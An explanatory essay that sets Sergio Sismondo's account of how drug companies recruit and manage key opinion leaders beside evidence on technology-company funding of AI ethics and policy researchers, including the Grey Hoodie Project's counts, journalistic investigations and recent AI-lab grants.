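# Key opinion leaders and industry-funded experts on AI ethics and policy

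## What is a key opinion leader, and how do drug companies make one?

A key opinion leader (KOL) is a respected doctor or researcher whom a company engages to influence the views of peers. The term is used mostly in the drug industry, where companies pay doctors to give talks, sit on advisory boards, run clinical trials and put their names to journal articles. Other doctors tend to trust these doctors more than they trust sales representatives. There is now a similar worry about academics who take technology companies' money to study the ethics and policy of artificial intelligence (AI). Medicine is a sensible place to start because researchers have been measuring the effects of company money there since the 1990s.

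The sociologist Sergio Sismondo, of Queen's University in Canada, described the system most fully in his book *Ghost-Managed Medicine* (2018). Drug companies guard their marketing plans, but they hand much of the work to outside agencies, which have to advertise, network and compare notes. Sismondo therefore went to the agencies' conferences. The opening chapter, *Power and Knowledge in Drug Marketing*, lists thirteen that he attended and four more that his research associates attended. He also read trade newsletters and drew on interviews and court documents.

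These sources are not fully reliable, because people who speak at marketing conferences are promoting themselves, and Sismondo warns that they are likely to exaggerate their influence. He describes his book as a picture of the industry's aspirations and strategies, not of a fully achieved "hegemony", the Italian philosopher Antonio Gramsci's word for dominance that people come to accept as common sense. In their *Review of Ghost-Managed Medicine*, the anthropologist Murphy Halliburton and his students complain that the book never develops this idea. The book is much better evidence of what companies try to do than of how completely they succeed.

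Drug companies try to do what Sismondo calls "ghost management". A company and its agents control or shape research, analysis, writing and talks, which then appear under the names of key opinion leaders (KOLs) as independent work.

### From an election study to a sales technique

Paul Lazarsfeld, a sociologist at Columbia University, studied how Americans made up their minds in the 1940 presidential election and coined the term "opinion leader" for a person with unusual influence among friends and peers. His research bureau earned part of its income by working for companies. In the 1950s Pfizer asked the bureau whether to keep advertising a new drug in the *Journal of the American Medical Association*, according to a former member's recollections cited in *Medical Innovation Revisited* (Van den Bulte and Lilien, 2001). Lazarsfeld's student Elihu Katz replied by telling Pfizer about the bureau's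 work on opinion leaders, according to Sismondo's later talk, *Pharma's key opinion leaders*. The advertising study became a study of how doctors influence each other.

The drug was tetracycline, an antibiotic. Katz and his colleagues had interviewers question 228 doctors in four small Illinois cities. Each doctor named up to three colleagues he asked for advice and up to three he discussed his practice with. Pharmacy records showed when each of 125 general practitioners first prescribed the drug. Prescribing seemed to spread in a chain reaction among the well-connected doctors, and the researchers advised Pfizer to use opinion leaders systematically and explained how. Sismondo reports in *Possession*, his chapter on KOLs, that Pfizer liked the advice enough to pay them to keep the results out of medical journals. The study, when it was published, disguised the drug as "Gammanym". The full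 version, a 1966 book called *Medical Innovation*, became a classic of research on social networks.

Other companies picked up the idea, and its meaning shifted. Lazarsfeld's opinion leaders had influence whether or not anyone recruited them. Watermeadow Medical, an agency that works for drug companies, describes KOLs as people "who we co-opt into our development and marketing strategies".

### Physician KOLs

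Sismondo sorts KOLs into two groups. Physician KOLs are practising doctors whom companies pay mainly to give company-prepared talks to other doctors. Researcher KOLs are established scientists who advise, speak, run trials and sign articles, and whose value depends on seeming independent. Some people move from one group to the other, as "Dr Kessel" did (Sismondo gives all his KOLs pseudonyms beginning with K). Kessel started with dinner talks in the 1980s and is now a professor in his fifties with more than five hundred publications. Sismondo heard him speak in Philadelphia at a conference for drug-company managers on how to manage people like him.

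A sales representative usually makes the first approach, since representatives know which local doctors speak well. The psychiatrist Daniel Carlat described in the *New York Times* how a representative of the drug company Wyeth came to his Massachusetts office in 2001 and asked whether he would like to talk to other doctors about the antidepressant Effexor XR. Wyeth would pay $500 for a one-hour lunchtime talk, or $750 if he had to drive an hour. First it would fly him to New York for training and put him up for two nights in a Midtown hotel. Most companies also have their marketing and medical departments vet the doctors their representatives nominate, because a representative might be tempted to reward good customers with speaking contracts.

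Training takes two or three days. New speakers learn about the clinical research and the drug's approval, along with scripted answers to common questions. The company supplies the slides, which its lawyers have reviewed word by word, and speakers may not change them. This is partly because US law restricts what a company may say about unapproved uses of a drug, but the script also ensures that every speaker delivers the company's message. The representative books the room, sends the invitations and sets out the food, so the doctor only has to give the talk.

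The company may then check whether paying the speaker increased prescriptions. "Key opinion leaders were salespeople for us," said Kimberly Elliott, a former sales representative. She said her side tracked prescriptions before and after each presentation and did not invite speakers back if they had made too little difference. Managers have since become nervous about this tracking, because sales records make it hard to convince a government investigator that a talk was educational.

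Most physician KOLs get $500 to $1,000 a talk, and a busy one can make a second income this way. Dr Koch, a psychiatrist, earned more than $100,000 a year from talks. Companies typically run thousands of talks a year for each heavily promoted drug. In Australia, a small market, disclosures from 42 companies covering 2011 to 2015 show an average of over 600 events a week for more than 10,000 attendees, with food at 90% of the events. Some of these events may not have had a paid speaker. Purdue, the maker of the opioid painkiller OxyContin, had 2,500 doctors on its list of speakers, about 1,000 of them active, and sponsored more than 20,000 educational events.

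Former drug company representatives say they wanted the speakers, as well as the audience, to prescribe more, either out of gratitude or because the training had persuaded them. In extreme cases, the speaking fees are bribes. In a legal case against Insys Therapeutics, which sold a fentanyl product, a former representative recalled her sales director saying that the speaker programme was simply a way to pay doctors for prescriptions.

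But the talks seem to sell drugs to the people who hear them. A study by the drug company Merck estimated that meetings led by KOLs had almost double the return of meetings led by sales representatives. Sismondo argues that a KOL not only passes on trial results but also gives listeners an example to follow, that of a responsible doctor who has read the evidence and now prescribes the drug.

### Researcher KOLs

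By the time Sismondo heard him speak, Kessel had long since moved on from presenting company slides to presenting his own research. He began by disclosing his ties to drug companies, with apparent pride. In the past decade he had consulted for the maker of every compound developed for depression or bipolar disorder. Six companies had paid him for talks in the past three years, and four had recently funded his research.

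Drug companies use specialist firms, rather than relying on their sales forces, to find potential key opinion leaders by mapping citations and professional networks. The first approach is often an invitation to join an advisory board, whose official purpose is to give advice. Mr Lange, an industry consultant, told a conference about boards that had a great agenda and proper minutes and met every quarter, while the minutes sat unread in a filing cabinet. Sismondo grants that some boards do seek advice, but he thinks most exist to recruit the people who sit on them.

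Once recruited, a researcher has many reasons to stay. Companies pay for studies, propose trials, and offer KOLs a part in running them. They also invite KOLs to lecture at conferences, usually for $2,500 or more, and to teach the courses that doctors must take to keep their accreditation. A sponsor is not allowed to control the content of such a course, but it can fund the speaker's research and help prepare the talk, which gives it most of that control. Some KOLs go on to advise drug regulators.

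Companies also offer authorship. Agencies known as publication planners decide which articles a drug needs, have a team write them and then find academics to serve as authors. The manuscripts typically reach those academics "fully analyzed", according to *How to make opinion leaders and influence people* (2015), an article in the Canadian Medical Association's journal. Each article and conference slot adds to a researcher's standing, which makes the researcher more useful to the next company.

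Kessel was once an expert witness in a court case where lawyers trying to discredit him produced the "individual management plan" that the company being sued had drawn up for him. It listed who would meet him, when, and with what expected result, and what the company would invite him to do next. He told the managers in his audience that he was not naive, but that he wanted companies to treat him as a partner. They responded by suggesting nicer names, such as "opinion leader engagement" and "managing experiences". Most soon went back to saying "KOL management", and Sismondo notes that nobody suggested changing any of the activities.

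The managers had good reason to care about how the relationship looked. At another such conference, a consultant asked what a KOL's single most important asset was and answered, "Credibility." A researcher who seems to work for the sales force loses standing with colleagues and is then of little use to the company. This is why so much of the management consists of career help, which a researcher can accept without feeling bought.

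### How KOLs defend the work

Sismondo had his research assistant, Zdenka Chloubova, interview fourteen KOLs, each of whom had received more than $100,000 from drug companies in a single year. The doctors all started justifying what they did without being asked.

Dr Kramer was one of the very few who put money first, admitting that "it's really about earning extra money". The others called the fees fair pay for time away from their patients and preferred to talk about teaching. Dr King reasoned that he might see 20 patients a day in his office, but if he helped 20 or 30 primary-care doctors treat a disease better, he would reach all their patients too. Almost everyone insisted that they believed in the products. Dr Kourakis said that his own parents were on many of the drugs he spoke for.

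These KOLs need not have been lying, and Sismondo says that what KOLs communicate will often be sound medical science. But he gives three reasons for concern even when they are sincere. First, the companies work hard to shape KOLs' beliefs and loyalties, so the sincerity is partly the companies' doing, and it is useful to them. Second, the payments create a conflict of interest, meaning a tie that could bias someone's professional judgement whether or not it does, and Sismondo finds it hard to imagine that sums this large have no effect. Third, the companies choose both the speakers and the information. If ten experts hold honest and differing opinions of a drug, and the company chooses the three who like it best to speak, the doctors in the audience get a skewed picture even though nobody has lied or changed their mind.

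The selection argument is the hardest of the three to answer, because it would hold even if money never swayed anyone. The interviewees also said the least about it. In the paper on the interviews, *You're Not Just a Paid Monkey Reading Slides*, Sismondo observes that KOLs rarely address the companies' wider influence on medical knowledge.

A KOL can increase a drug's sales without recommending it. *Are you being managed?*, a review of Sismondo's book by the psychiatrist Jon Jureidini (2021), gives the example of Australian KOLs who campaigned for more screening and treatment of depression in young people but declined to push antidepressants as the first treatment. General practitioners mostly treat depression with medication, so sales go up anyway. Jureidini also thinks Sismondo understates how unaware KOLs are that they serve the industry. He prefers the book's harsher image of them as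 zombies doing the industry's bidding, and argues that the best KOLs have no idea that they are anyone's creation.

The interviews only partly support his view. Dr Keith said that promotional talks are meant to help the company sell its drug, and he gives them regularly. Kessel also knew what the companies wanted from him. Fourteen very well-paid speakers can't show how common this awareness is, but it does not seem to make people stop giving the talks.

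### Did companies find opinion leaders or create them?

Katz and his colleagues had paid little attention to advertising in the tetracycline study. Van den Bulte and Lilien later reanalyzed the data with advertising included, and the results were awkward for the original study.

They had reasons to doubt the influence of colleagues even before analyzing the data. Tetracycline was closely related to antibiotics that doctors already used. It had fewer side effects, cost the same, and doctors could quickly see whether it worked, so they had little need for a trusted colleague's advice. Lederle, the first company to sell it, budgeted for 105 mailings to every doctor in the United States in the first year. When the original researchers asked doctors what had first influenced them to adopt the drug, 57% credited sales representatives and 7% credited colleagues.

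Their statistical model estimates the chance that a doctor who has not yet prescribed the drug will start in a given month. That chance depends on the doctor's own characteristics, such as age and number of journals received, and on how many of the relevant peers had already started by the month before. With only these ingredients, peers appear to matter a lot: a doctor with the greatest possible exposure to earlier prescribers had two to three times the odds of starting as a doctor with none. Van den Bulte and Lilien then added the number of advertising pages in three medical magazines. Since the effect of an advertisement lingers and fades, they let it decay by a quarter each month:

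M(t) = m(t) + 0.75 × M(t − 1)

Here m(t) is the advertising in month t, and M(t) is the accumulated advertising still influencing readers. The analysis tested four measures of peer influence on 121 doctors over 17 months. Once Lederle's advertising was included in the model, none of the four measures had a statistically significant effect. Advertising had a significant effect, clearly in three versions of the model and more weakly in the fourth.

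This does not prove that colleagues had no influence. The advertising figure is the same for every doctor in a given month, and it rose together with exposure to peers (correlations of 0.68 to 0.80), so their effects are hard to separate. Van den Bulte and Lilien concede that they could have missed subtle effects. But they did show that the tetracycline data did not firmly support the advice that Katz and his colleagues had given Pfizer.

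Opinion leaders can matter in other cases. *Opinion Leadership and Social Contagion in New Product Diffusion* (Iyengar, Van den Bulte and Valente, 2011), a later study of another drug, found that doctors did influence one another, even after accounting for marketing. SUPPORT Summaries (2016), which condenses systematic reviews, reports on 18 studies that used local opinion leaders to improve medical practice and concludes, with moderate certainty, that the method probably works. Most of those studies combined opinion leaders with other measures, such as reminders or workshops.

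The drug industry based much of its marketing on a finding that was probably wrong, yet the marketing seems to be profitable. Sismondo argues that the companies made the finding true, and he calls the original research a self-fulfilling prophecy. Lazarsfeld looked for people who already had influence, whereas a drug company can take a doctor with no particular standing and provide training, material and audiences of colleagues until the doctor has some influence. For researchers, the companies supply articles and places on conference programs.

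This is convincing for physician KOLs, because the sales representative visibly assembles the audience. Kessel's case is harder to judge, because with five hundred publications he might well have become eminent without the companies' help.

### Why conflict of interest explains only part of the bias

In *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*, Sismondo (2021) calls the larger damage "epistemic corruption", meaning that a knowledge system loses its integrity and stops providing the trusted knowledge that people expect of it. Doctors usually attribute this to conflicts of interest, in which a company's payments bias a researcher's judgement and the results favour the company. Sismondo accepts that this happens, citing evidence that payments influence what doctors prescribe and that financial ties bias the committees that write treatment guidelines.

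But he thinks the diagnosis misses much of what goes on. About 70 to 75% of the industry's spending on clinical trials goes to contract research organisations, firms that run trials for hire, and the rest goes to independent researchers. The company or its contractors design the trial, analyse the data and draft the article. The academic author has limited opportunity to contribute, so the process involves little independent judgement for money to influence.

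He calls this "grafting", after the gardener's technique of joining a fruiting branch to the roots of another plant. The company produces its own research and attaches it to medical science, so that it benefits from the trust that other people's research has earned. KOLs help by signing the articles and presenting the results in the places where doctors are used to hearing about science.

The main evidence that sponsorship skews the record is a 2017 review from Cochrane, an organisation that pools the results of medical studies. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* covered 75 studies, which together compared more than 8,000 trials by Sismondo's count. Company-sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely as others to report favourable results on whether the product worked (95% confidence interval 1.17 to 1.37), and 1.34 times as likely to draw favourable overall conclusions (1.19 to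 1.51). At the first ratio, if 50 out of 100 independent studies favoured a product, about 64 out of 100 company studies would. The reviewers rated the evidence as moderate in quality for the results and low for the conclusions. They had only four papers on harms and could not draw a useful conclusion from them.

The company studies were no sloppier than other studies by the usual standards. Cochrane found no difference in how researchers assigned patients to treatments, kept track of them or selected outcomes to report, and the company studies did better at blinding (concealing who got which treatment). However, their conclusions matched their results less often. The bias must therefore enter somewhere that the standard checks don't cover. Sismondo suggests that a company can choose a comparison drug, a dose or a group of patients that will make its product look better. It can also publish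 favorable results and withhold unfavorable ones, as happened with antidepressants.

Companies have good reason to drop weak drugs before paying for a large trial, so some of the gap may exist because they test better drugs. Sismondo is therefore too quick to write that "one can only conclude" that industry funding biases trials. But better drugs alone would not explain why conclusions go further than the results support, or why failed trials go unpublished.

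The Cochrane figures are also no evidence for grafting over conflict of interest, since either would produce them. A newer study, *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022*, helps a little by comparing trials that all had some company money. Results favoured the sponsor in 92% of trials that companies funded alone and 80% of those with mixed funding. The gap was similar between trials with a company employee among the authors (92%) and those without (79%). This fits the idea that company control matters as well as money. But leaving the statistics entirely to company analysts made a smaller difference, which could be due to chance.

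Researchers disagree about how bad the resulting science is. Sismondo repeatedly says that much of it is respectable. Jureidini, who has co-written a book on the subject, finds this far too generous. He says that Sismondo offers little evidence of good industry science and no effective defence against the charge that the whole system is fatally flawed. Cochrane's findings on method give Sismondo some support. Jureidini can point to a trial of the antidepressant citalopram in children. He and two colleagues used documents from a lawsuit to show that employees of Forest Laboratories had published conclusions about the drug's safety and efficacy that the trial data could not support. Sismondo also cites this analysis as his example of ghost management turning into outright misconduct.

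## How much technology-company money reaches people who study AI's ethics and policy?

Nobody appears to have compared the results of research on AI's ethics and policy by who paid for it, as Cochrane's reviewers could with thousands of drug trials. The best-known evidence is a simpler count in *The Grey Hoodie Project* (Abdalla and Abdalla, 2021) of how many computer science professors at four universities had ever received money from or worked for a large technology company. Mohamed Abdalla was then a doctoral student in computer science at the University of Toronto, and his brother Moustafa was at Harvard Medical School.

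### The comparison with tobacco

The brothers modelled their argument on the tobacco industry, not the drug industry. In 1952 *Reader's Digest* published an article on the link between smoking and lung cancer, and by 1954 demand for cigarettes was falling. On the advice of a public relations firm, the tobacco companies ran an advertisement in more than 400 newspapers, promising to cooperate with the people who protect public health. They also set up a body, later called the Council for Tobacco Research, to fund independent research.

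The Council had distinguished scientists on its advisory board, and by 1986 it could cite more than $130 million in funding and nearly 2,600 papers. But lawyers usually decided what to fund, and they turned down any proposal that treated nicotine as addictive or smoking as dangerous. Most of the money went to research unrelated to the health effects of tobacco. Some went to studies of other possible causes of lung disease, such as keeping birds as pets. The companies could still use the grants as evidence of good character. At a 1990 liability trial in Mississippi, lawyers showed jurors a list of every university and medical school the Council supported.

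Project Whitecoat was more direct. Philip Morris secretly looked for European scientists with no previous links to tobacco who might testify against regulation of second-hand smoke. The brothers named their paper after it, replacing the white coat with a programmer's hoodie.

From this history they identify four goals a company can pursue by funding universities: looking socially responsible, influencing the universities' decisions and events, influencing which questions scientists study, and finding receptive academics it can use. They then look for technology companies' version of each. For events, for example, they checked the ethics workshops at NeurIPS, the leading machine learning conference, from 2015 to 2019. All but one had an organiser with a current or recent Big Tech affiliation, and the exception featured four heads of AI from big banks. Google had also sponsored FAccT, a conference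 on the fairness and accountability of computer systems, in every year they checked. Sponsorship was still cheap in 2023, when $75,000 bought a company a logo at the venue and thanks in the opening and closing remarks, according to Parviainen's *Big Tech's Capitalization of AI Ethics*.

The brothers do not accuse technology companies of intending to influence academia, "as we cannot prove this claim". Lawsuits revealed the tobacco companies' motives by exposing their internal documents, but technology companies had faced no comparable litigation by 2021. The brothers argue that company money distorts research whether or not anyone intends it to.

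The brothers also admit that they chose tobacco partly for the "negative gut reaction" it provokes. Early readers had trusted peer review to catch any bias, and the brothers wanted them to ask themselves whether they would trust it with tobacco research. Academics at another conference rejected the paper as "conspiratorial", according to a profile of Mohamed in the British magazine New Statesman.

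The brothers acknowledge some of the comparison's weaknesses. Most people think technology companies have done more good than harm, and it is much harder to show that a recommendation algorithm has damaged democracy than to point to a smoker's death. Academics may also need a company's permission to study its system, so some ties are hard to avoid. The tobacco history is a reasonable guide to what to look for, but it is not evidence of what technology companies are doing.

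### Counting ties at four universities

For the count, the brothers chose 14 companies after discussions with other researchers and a vote. The list included Google, Microsoft, Facebook, Amazon, Nvidia and OpenAI, but left out Oracle, Cisco and several others. In an interview, the Future of Life Institute's *Mohamed Abdalla on Big Tech, Ethics-washing, and the Threat on Academic Integrity* (2020), Mohamed defended the short list by arguing that adding companies could only strengthen the conclusions.

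They then went through the public web pages and CVs of 267 tenure-track research professors in computer science at Toronto, MIT, Stanford and Berkeley. For each professor, they recorded yes, no or unknown for whether any of the 14 companies had given the person a grant or award, whether one had paid for any of their graduate or postdoctoral training, and whether one had ever employed them, even as an intern, consultant or visiting researcher. They counted 49 of the professors as working on AI ethics because each had published at least one paper on the ethics or social effects of AI between January 2015 and April 2020.

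Of these 49 professors, 19 had received direct funding, 14 had not, and 16 had not published enough information to tell. The paper's headline figure of 58% is 19 out of the 33 known cases. The true share of all 49 is between 39%, if none of the 16 unknown professors had taken company money, and 71%, if all of them had. This range assumes that the 14 counted as unfunded had listed all their grants. The 58% may well be too high, because a single award on a web page was enough to count a professor as funded, while counting one as unfunded required a fairly complete CV.

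The figures are much higher when ties include past jobs and student funding as well as grants. Of the 33 known cases, 32 (97%) had at least one such tie, which is 65% of all 49.

| Professors | Direct funding, known cases | Direct funding, share of all | Any tie, known cases | Any tie, share of all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All computer science (267) | 77 of 149 (52%) | 29% | 125 of 148 (84%) | 47% |
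| Working on AI (135) | 48 of 83 (58%) | 36% | 75 of 85 (88%) | 56% |
| At least one AI ethics paper (49) | 19 of 33 (58%) | 39% | 32 of 33 (97%) | 65% |

The brothers also searched *Nature* and *Science* for commentaries on machine learning and topics such as fairness, bias and ethics. They found 17 by academics or industry researchers that dealt with AI's effects on society. Ten of these (59%) had at least one author with a past or present tie to one of the companies. The sample is small, and an article with more authors is more likely to include one with a tie.

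### Do companies single out ethicists?

The 58% rate of direct funding among ethics professors was the same as the rate among AI professors in general (48 of 83), so it doesn't suggest that companies seek out people who study ethics. The simplest explanation is that companies fund AI researchers, some of whom also write about ethics. Ethics professors were more likely to have a tie of any kind (97% against 88%), but the difference is only about three people. Of the 33 ethics professors, 32 had a tie, compared with the 29 expected at the general AI rate.

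This weakens the case that companies are buying ethicists in particular, but the conflict of interest remains. A professor who writes about Google's products with a Google grant has the same conflict whether or not Google set out to fund an ethicist.

The 97% is the less useful of the two headline figures because a student's summer internship counts as much as a large current grant. Mohamed Abdalla interned at Google in 2017, so he would count as having a tie. Such histories are common in the field. *Irresponsible AI* (Hernandez-Garcia, Volokhova and colleagues, 2025) cites data showing that 70% of new PhDs in AI-related fields at US and Canadian universities went into industry in 2020, up from 21% in 2004. Abdalla and his brother suspect that repeated friendly contact makes people more likely to adopt the companies' view of ethics, but they did not test this. They say they do not mean that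 a student fellowship will consciously bias a professor ten years later.

Even the direct-funding figure doesn't show how much money was given, when, or for what. The brothers write that 58% of AI ethics faculty "are looking to Big Tech for money", but this claim is stronger than their data support, because some of these professors may have won one small award years ago for work on another subject.

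The sample is also odd for a study of ethicists. Anyone with one paper in five years qualifies, so it will include people who mostly do technical work. It leaves out philosophers, lawyers and social scientists unless they hold a post in computer science. The brothers warn that four elite universities cannot represent all of academia.

The published tables also contain an error. In the breakdown of AI professors with any tie, the Stanford and Berkeley rows repeat the numbers for ethics professors, so the four universities add up to 103 people instead of the stated 135. The total is probably right, because it matches the number of AI professors in the direct-funding table. Subtracting Toronto and MIT from 135 also leaves 62, the number of AI professors that table gives for Stanford and Berkeley together. This looks like a copying mistake that doesn't affect the 88%, but the two faulty rows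 are not usable.

The most important limit is that the brothers counted ties but did not measure their effects. They did not compare what funded and unfunded professors write, so their count cannot show that the money changed anyone's conclusions or choice of topic.

### Company money at universities and policy institutes

Many of the people missing from the count work at institutes that advise governments on technology. Journalists have done most of the tracing of company money there. Williams (2019), in *How Big Tech funds the debate on AI ethics*, used freedom of information laws to find that Google had given the University of Oxford at least £17 million over five years. Much of this paid for technical research, but Google and DeepMind, the AI company it owns, also supported work on AI ethics at the Oxford Internet Institute. The institute said that only a small proportion of its funding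 came from business and that it names its corporate supporters on its website. But it would not say how much individual Google grants were worth, so the amount that went to ethics is unknown. Oxford confirmed that it had not rejected any offer from Google, Amazon, Facebook, Apple or Microsoft in those five years.

Other companies announced gifts specifically for ethics that year. Facebook promised $7.5 million for a new AI ethics institute at the Technical University of Munich. Amazon and the US National Science Foundation each committed up to $10 million over three years for research on fairness in AI.

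A second investigation, *How Google quietly funds Europe's leading tech policy institutes* (Clarke, Williams and Swindels, 2021), found that six leading institutes in the European Union had taken tens of millions of pounds in five years from Google, Facebook, Amazon and Microsoft. The money paid for research on subjects close to the companies' business, including AI ethics, privacy and competition. The Humboldt Institute for Internet and Society in Berlin had accepted almost €14 million from Google since 2012, and Google provided a third of its third-party funding.

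Some sums were much smaller. Google gave at least €50,000 a year towards a university chair held by a co-director of the Brussels Privacy Hub, which brings academics together with EU policymakers. It also funded a network of economists who study digital markets. The network's research grants were worth €8,000 in 2019–20 and €16,000 the next year. Neither the university nor the network disclosed how much Google had given in total. Researchers at the institutes said they felt no outward pressure to go easy on their funders, and Google said it had rigorous measures to protect their independence.

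Some of Google's critics have taken company money too. In 2017 an American group called the Campaign for Accountability claimed to have found 329 papers on policy questions of interest to Google that the company had "in some way funded". Its Tech Transparency Project later reported that Google had helped create new institutes and think tanks in Germany, France and the UK. Google questioned the research because the Campaign had received money from Oracle, which was fighting Google in court. Abdalla and Abdalla note the irony that Google was accepting that a funder's interests can be a reason to distrust research.

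### Has anyone counted since?

Nobody appears to have repeated the faculty study as of December 2026. The brothers stopped counting ethics papers in April 2020, before the release of ChatGPT and the founding of Anthropic, now a leading AI company.

Researchers still rely on the old figures. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) reproduces the chart of professors' ties. Gnewuch and Ruas (2025), in *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact*, cite the 59% as a share of papers on ethics and society in "top AI journals", but the figure represents 10 of 17 commentaries in two general science journals.

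Gnewuch and Ruas measured company funding across AI research as a whole. They examined almost 50,000 papers from ten leading AI conferences and found that about 10% of those from 2018 to 2022 acknowledged company funding. The share peaked at 11% in 2020 and fell to 9% in 2022. These are minimum figures because some authors may not have named their funders.

Companies are present more through their employees than through their grants. *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024* (Bosten and Kleinberg, 2025) checked author affiliations in 58,687 papers on language processing, the field that produced chatbots. About 28% of the papers had at least one author affiliated with a company, rising to more than one in three in 2024. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues also found that 7 of the 12 board members of the AI conference NeurIPS in 2025 had corporate affiliations.

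The closest thing to a successor to the Grey Hoodie study is about social media research. *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues, 2026) examined 295 articles in *Science*, *Nature*, *PNAS* and related journals for ties to Meta, Google, Microsoft and X. It counted only ties within the journal's disclosure period, which was three to five years. This is a much better test than counting ties from a whole career, although the study also counted having worked with a company's employees as a tie.

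They found such ties for 49% of the articles, but only 20% of the articles gave any sign of one. Of the 227 articles that explicitly declared no competing interests, 42% had a tie. But only 21% of the 1,210 authors had any tie, and the top tenth of authors accounted for 79% of the total years of company funding and collaboration. Authors who wrote six or more of the articles almost always had a tie.

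This concentration fits what *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues, 2025) calls "industrial selection", in which a company funds researchers whose work already suits it and the money helps them become more prominent. Sismondo has the same worry about how drug companies choose speakers. But the concentration could also arise because prominent researchers attract more money from all funders.

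In the social media study, company ties were unusually common in research on how people share misinformation and unusually rare in research on how the platforms themselves work. Research on sharing puts more of the responsibility on users, which would suit the companies, but the data cannot show that funding caused the difference.

The same researchers also tested how much public records miss by comparing journal editors' CVs with published funding statements and companies' lists of awards. The public records included only 14% of the years in which a company had funded an editor. The Grey Hoodie study used CVs, so it should have missed less, but it could find only what professors had chosen to post.

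Policy papers also have gaps in disclosure. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* reports that a 2024 proposal on how to base AI policy on science had seventeen authors, five of whom had undisclosed affiliations with for-profit companies. One of the five was Meta's vice president of AI research.

### Money from AI labs

AI developers now fund policy work directly. For example, OpenAI's *New policy ideas for the Intelligence Age* announced grants for 14 projects in August 2026. OpenAI will provide $1 million in cash, an average of about $71,000 per project, and up to another $1 million in credits for using its models. The grants follow from a policy paper OpenAI published in April, and the company says it wants recipients to test and challenge its ideas as well as build on them.

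Chalfant (2026) notes in *OpenAI funds new think tank projects* that the American recipients of OpenAI's grants come from across the political spectrum. They include the conservative American Enterprise Institute, the Progressive Policy Institute, and the Tax Foundation, which will study how to tax an economy changed by AI. The Centre for European Policy Studies in Brussels also received a grant. A few projects fall outside the usual scope of policy research, such as a prototype records system for Brazilian hospitals. The grants are small compared with Google's funding of the Humboldt Institute. OpenAI has published the full list of recipients.

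Some of the AI labs' giving falls outside this count. For example, the OpenAI Foundation's *Committing to communities* describes a fund for American charities that excludes academic research centres and think tanks.

Technology companies also pay research institutes for work. Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI, publishes a list of its clients. Between 2024 and 2026 it developed and audited a mathematics test for OpenAI and evaluated models for Google DeepMind. In 2026 it also gave technical advice to the EU's AI Office, which helps regulate these companies. Epoch AI may leave engagements worth less than $30,000 off the list, but it still publishes more than many institutes do.

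Money can also come from people close to a lab rather than from the lab itself. Crozier (2026), in *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells*, reported that allies of Anthropic back organisations that warn about AI's possible harms. A count of company grants would miss this support.

There is no good way to total this money. The Quincy Institute's *Think Tank Funding Tracker Provides Insight into Cheerleading of Iran War* (2026) describes a public database of donations from governments and military contractors to 75 leading American foreign policy think tanks, but the database does not track donations from technology companies. About 40% of the think tanks disclose no donors.

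## Do company-funded AI experts work like key opinion leaders?

Some company-funded AI experts work like key opinion leaders in some respects, but the evidence is much thinner than it is for drug companies. Sismondo listened to drug marketers explaining their methods at their own conferences. The evidence about AI experts consists of leaked documents, accounts by former insiders and news reports, many of them about Google. Applying Sismondo's account to AI experts is therefore an argument by analogy, and each part of the analogy needs its own evidence.

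Company-funded AI experts also hold different kinds of jobs and roles. Some are outside academics with a company grant or advisory role, and others work at institutes that companies help to fund. Both resemble researcher KOLs, because their support is more useful to a company if they seem independent. Companies also openly employ ethicists and policy researchers. These employees publish in the same places as academics, so their employer benefits from the trust people place in academic research. This is closer to what Sismondo calls grafting.

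One person can hold several of these positions. The Cambridge philosopher Henry Shevlin took up a new post called "Philosopher" at Google DeepMind in May 2026, according to Varsity's *Google DeepMind hires Cambridge academic for new ‘Philosopher’ role*. His professional profile (Shevlin, 2026) also lists a $50,000 research gift from Google and a continuing post as associate director of a Cambridge research centre on AI.

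| Feature | Drug companies | Technology companies | Strength of the AI evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection | Specialist firms map influential researchers | Insiders describe a search for sympathetic academics | Moderate |
| Career-building | Articles, trials and conference slots | Grants, data and advisory posts | Weak |
| Supplied content | Scripted slides and ghostwritten articles | Comments on academics' drafts, edits to employees' papers | Weak for academics, strong for Google's employees |
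| Payment | Usually $500 to $2,500 or more a talk | Grants and stipends, some of them large | Strong on the payments, weak on their effects |
| Seeming independent | Credibility is a KOL's main asset | Academic partners lend credibility to industry groups | Moderate |
| Handling of critics | Some firms advise "neutralizing" them | Critics left Google and a think tank it funded | Moderate, because the motives are in dispute |
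| Measured results | Prescriptions before and after a talk | No known counterpart | None |

### Looking for people who already agree

In October 2020, a leaked document revealed that Google planned to use "academic allies" to resist European plans for more competition in digital advertising, the New Statesman later reported. Sundar Pichai, chief executive of Google's parent company, apologised to Thierry Breton, the EU commissioner the plan targeted, and said he had neither seen nor sanctioned the plan, according to The Irish Times' *Google apologises to Thierry Breton over plan to target EU commissioner*. The document is still good evidence of how some Google staff thought about academics, but it doesn't show that any academic went along with the plan.

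William Fitzgerald, a former member of Google's policy and public relations department, said on Twitter that he had personally used a professor to influence policy, Abdalla and Abdalla report. He was replying to Google's statement that its work with universities was "not driven by policy influence in any way". This is his word against Google's, and he now works to limit the power of technology companies, according to Business Post's *For a long time in Google, I knew I was never going*.

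An anonymous researcher at a company-funded institute told the New Statesman in 2021 that companies usually look for uncritical academics whose beliefs already suit them, preferably ones with political connections. The researcher said companies then cultivate these academics, sometimes by offering data they badly want. Google has come close to confirming the part about shared beliefs. International Business Times' *Is Google paying academics to only research topics it agrees with?* quotes a statement in which Google said it was happy to "help amplify voices that support the principles of an open internet".

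The order of events at the Oxford Internet Institute fits this pattern, but there is an innocent explanation. In January 2017 Luciano Floridi, Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt published an article arguing that European data law gives people no right to an explanation of automated decisions about them. Google then funded work by the same researchers on auditing such decisions, and DeepMind funded a related project under Wachter. Williams found two relevant papers by Wachter and Mittelstadt that did not mention DeepMind's funding. The institute replied that both had recently written papers that acknowledged the funding, criticised the industry and called for stricter regulation. The researchers were also prominent experts on the subject, so the companies might have approached them whatever they had concluded.

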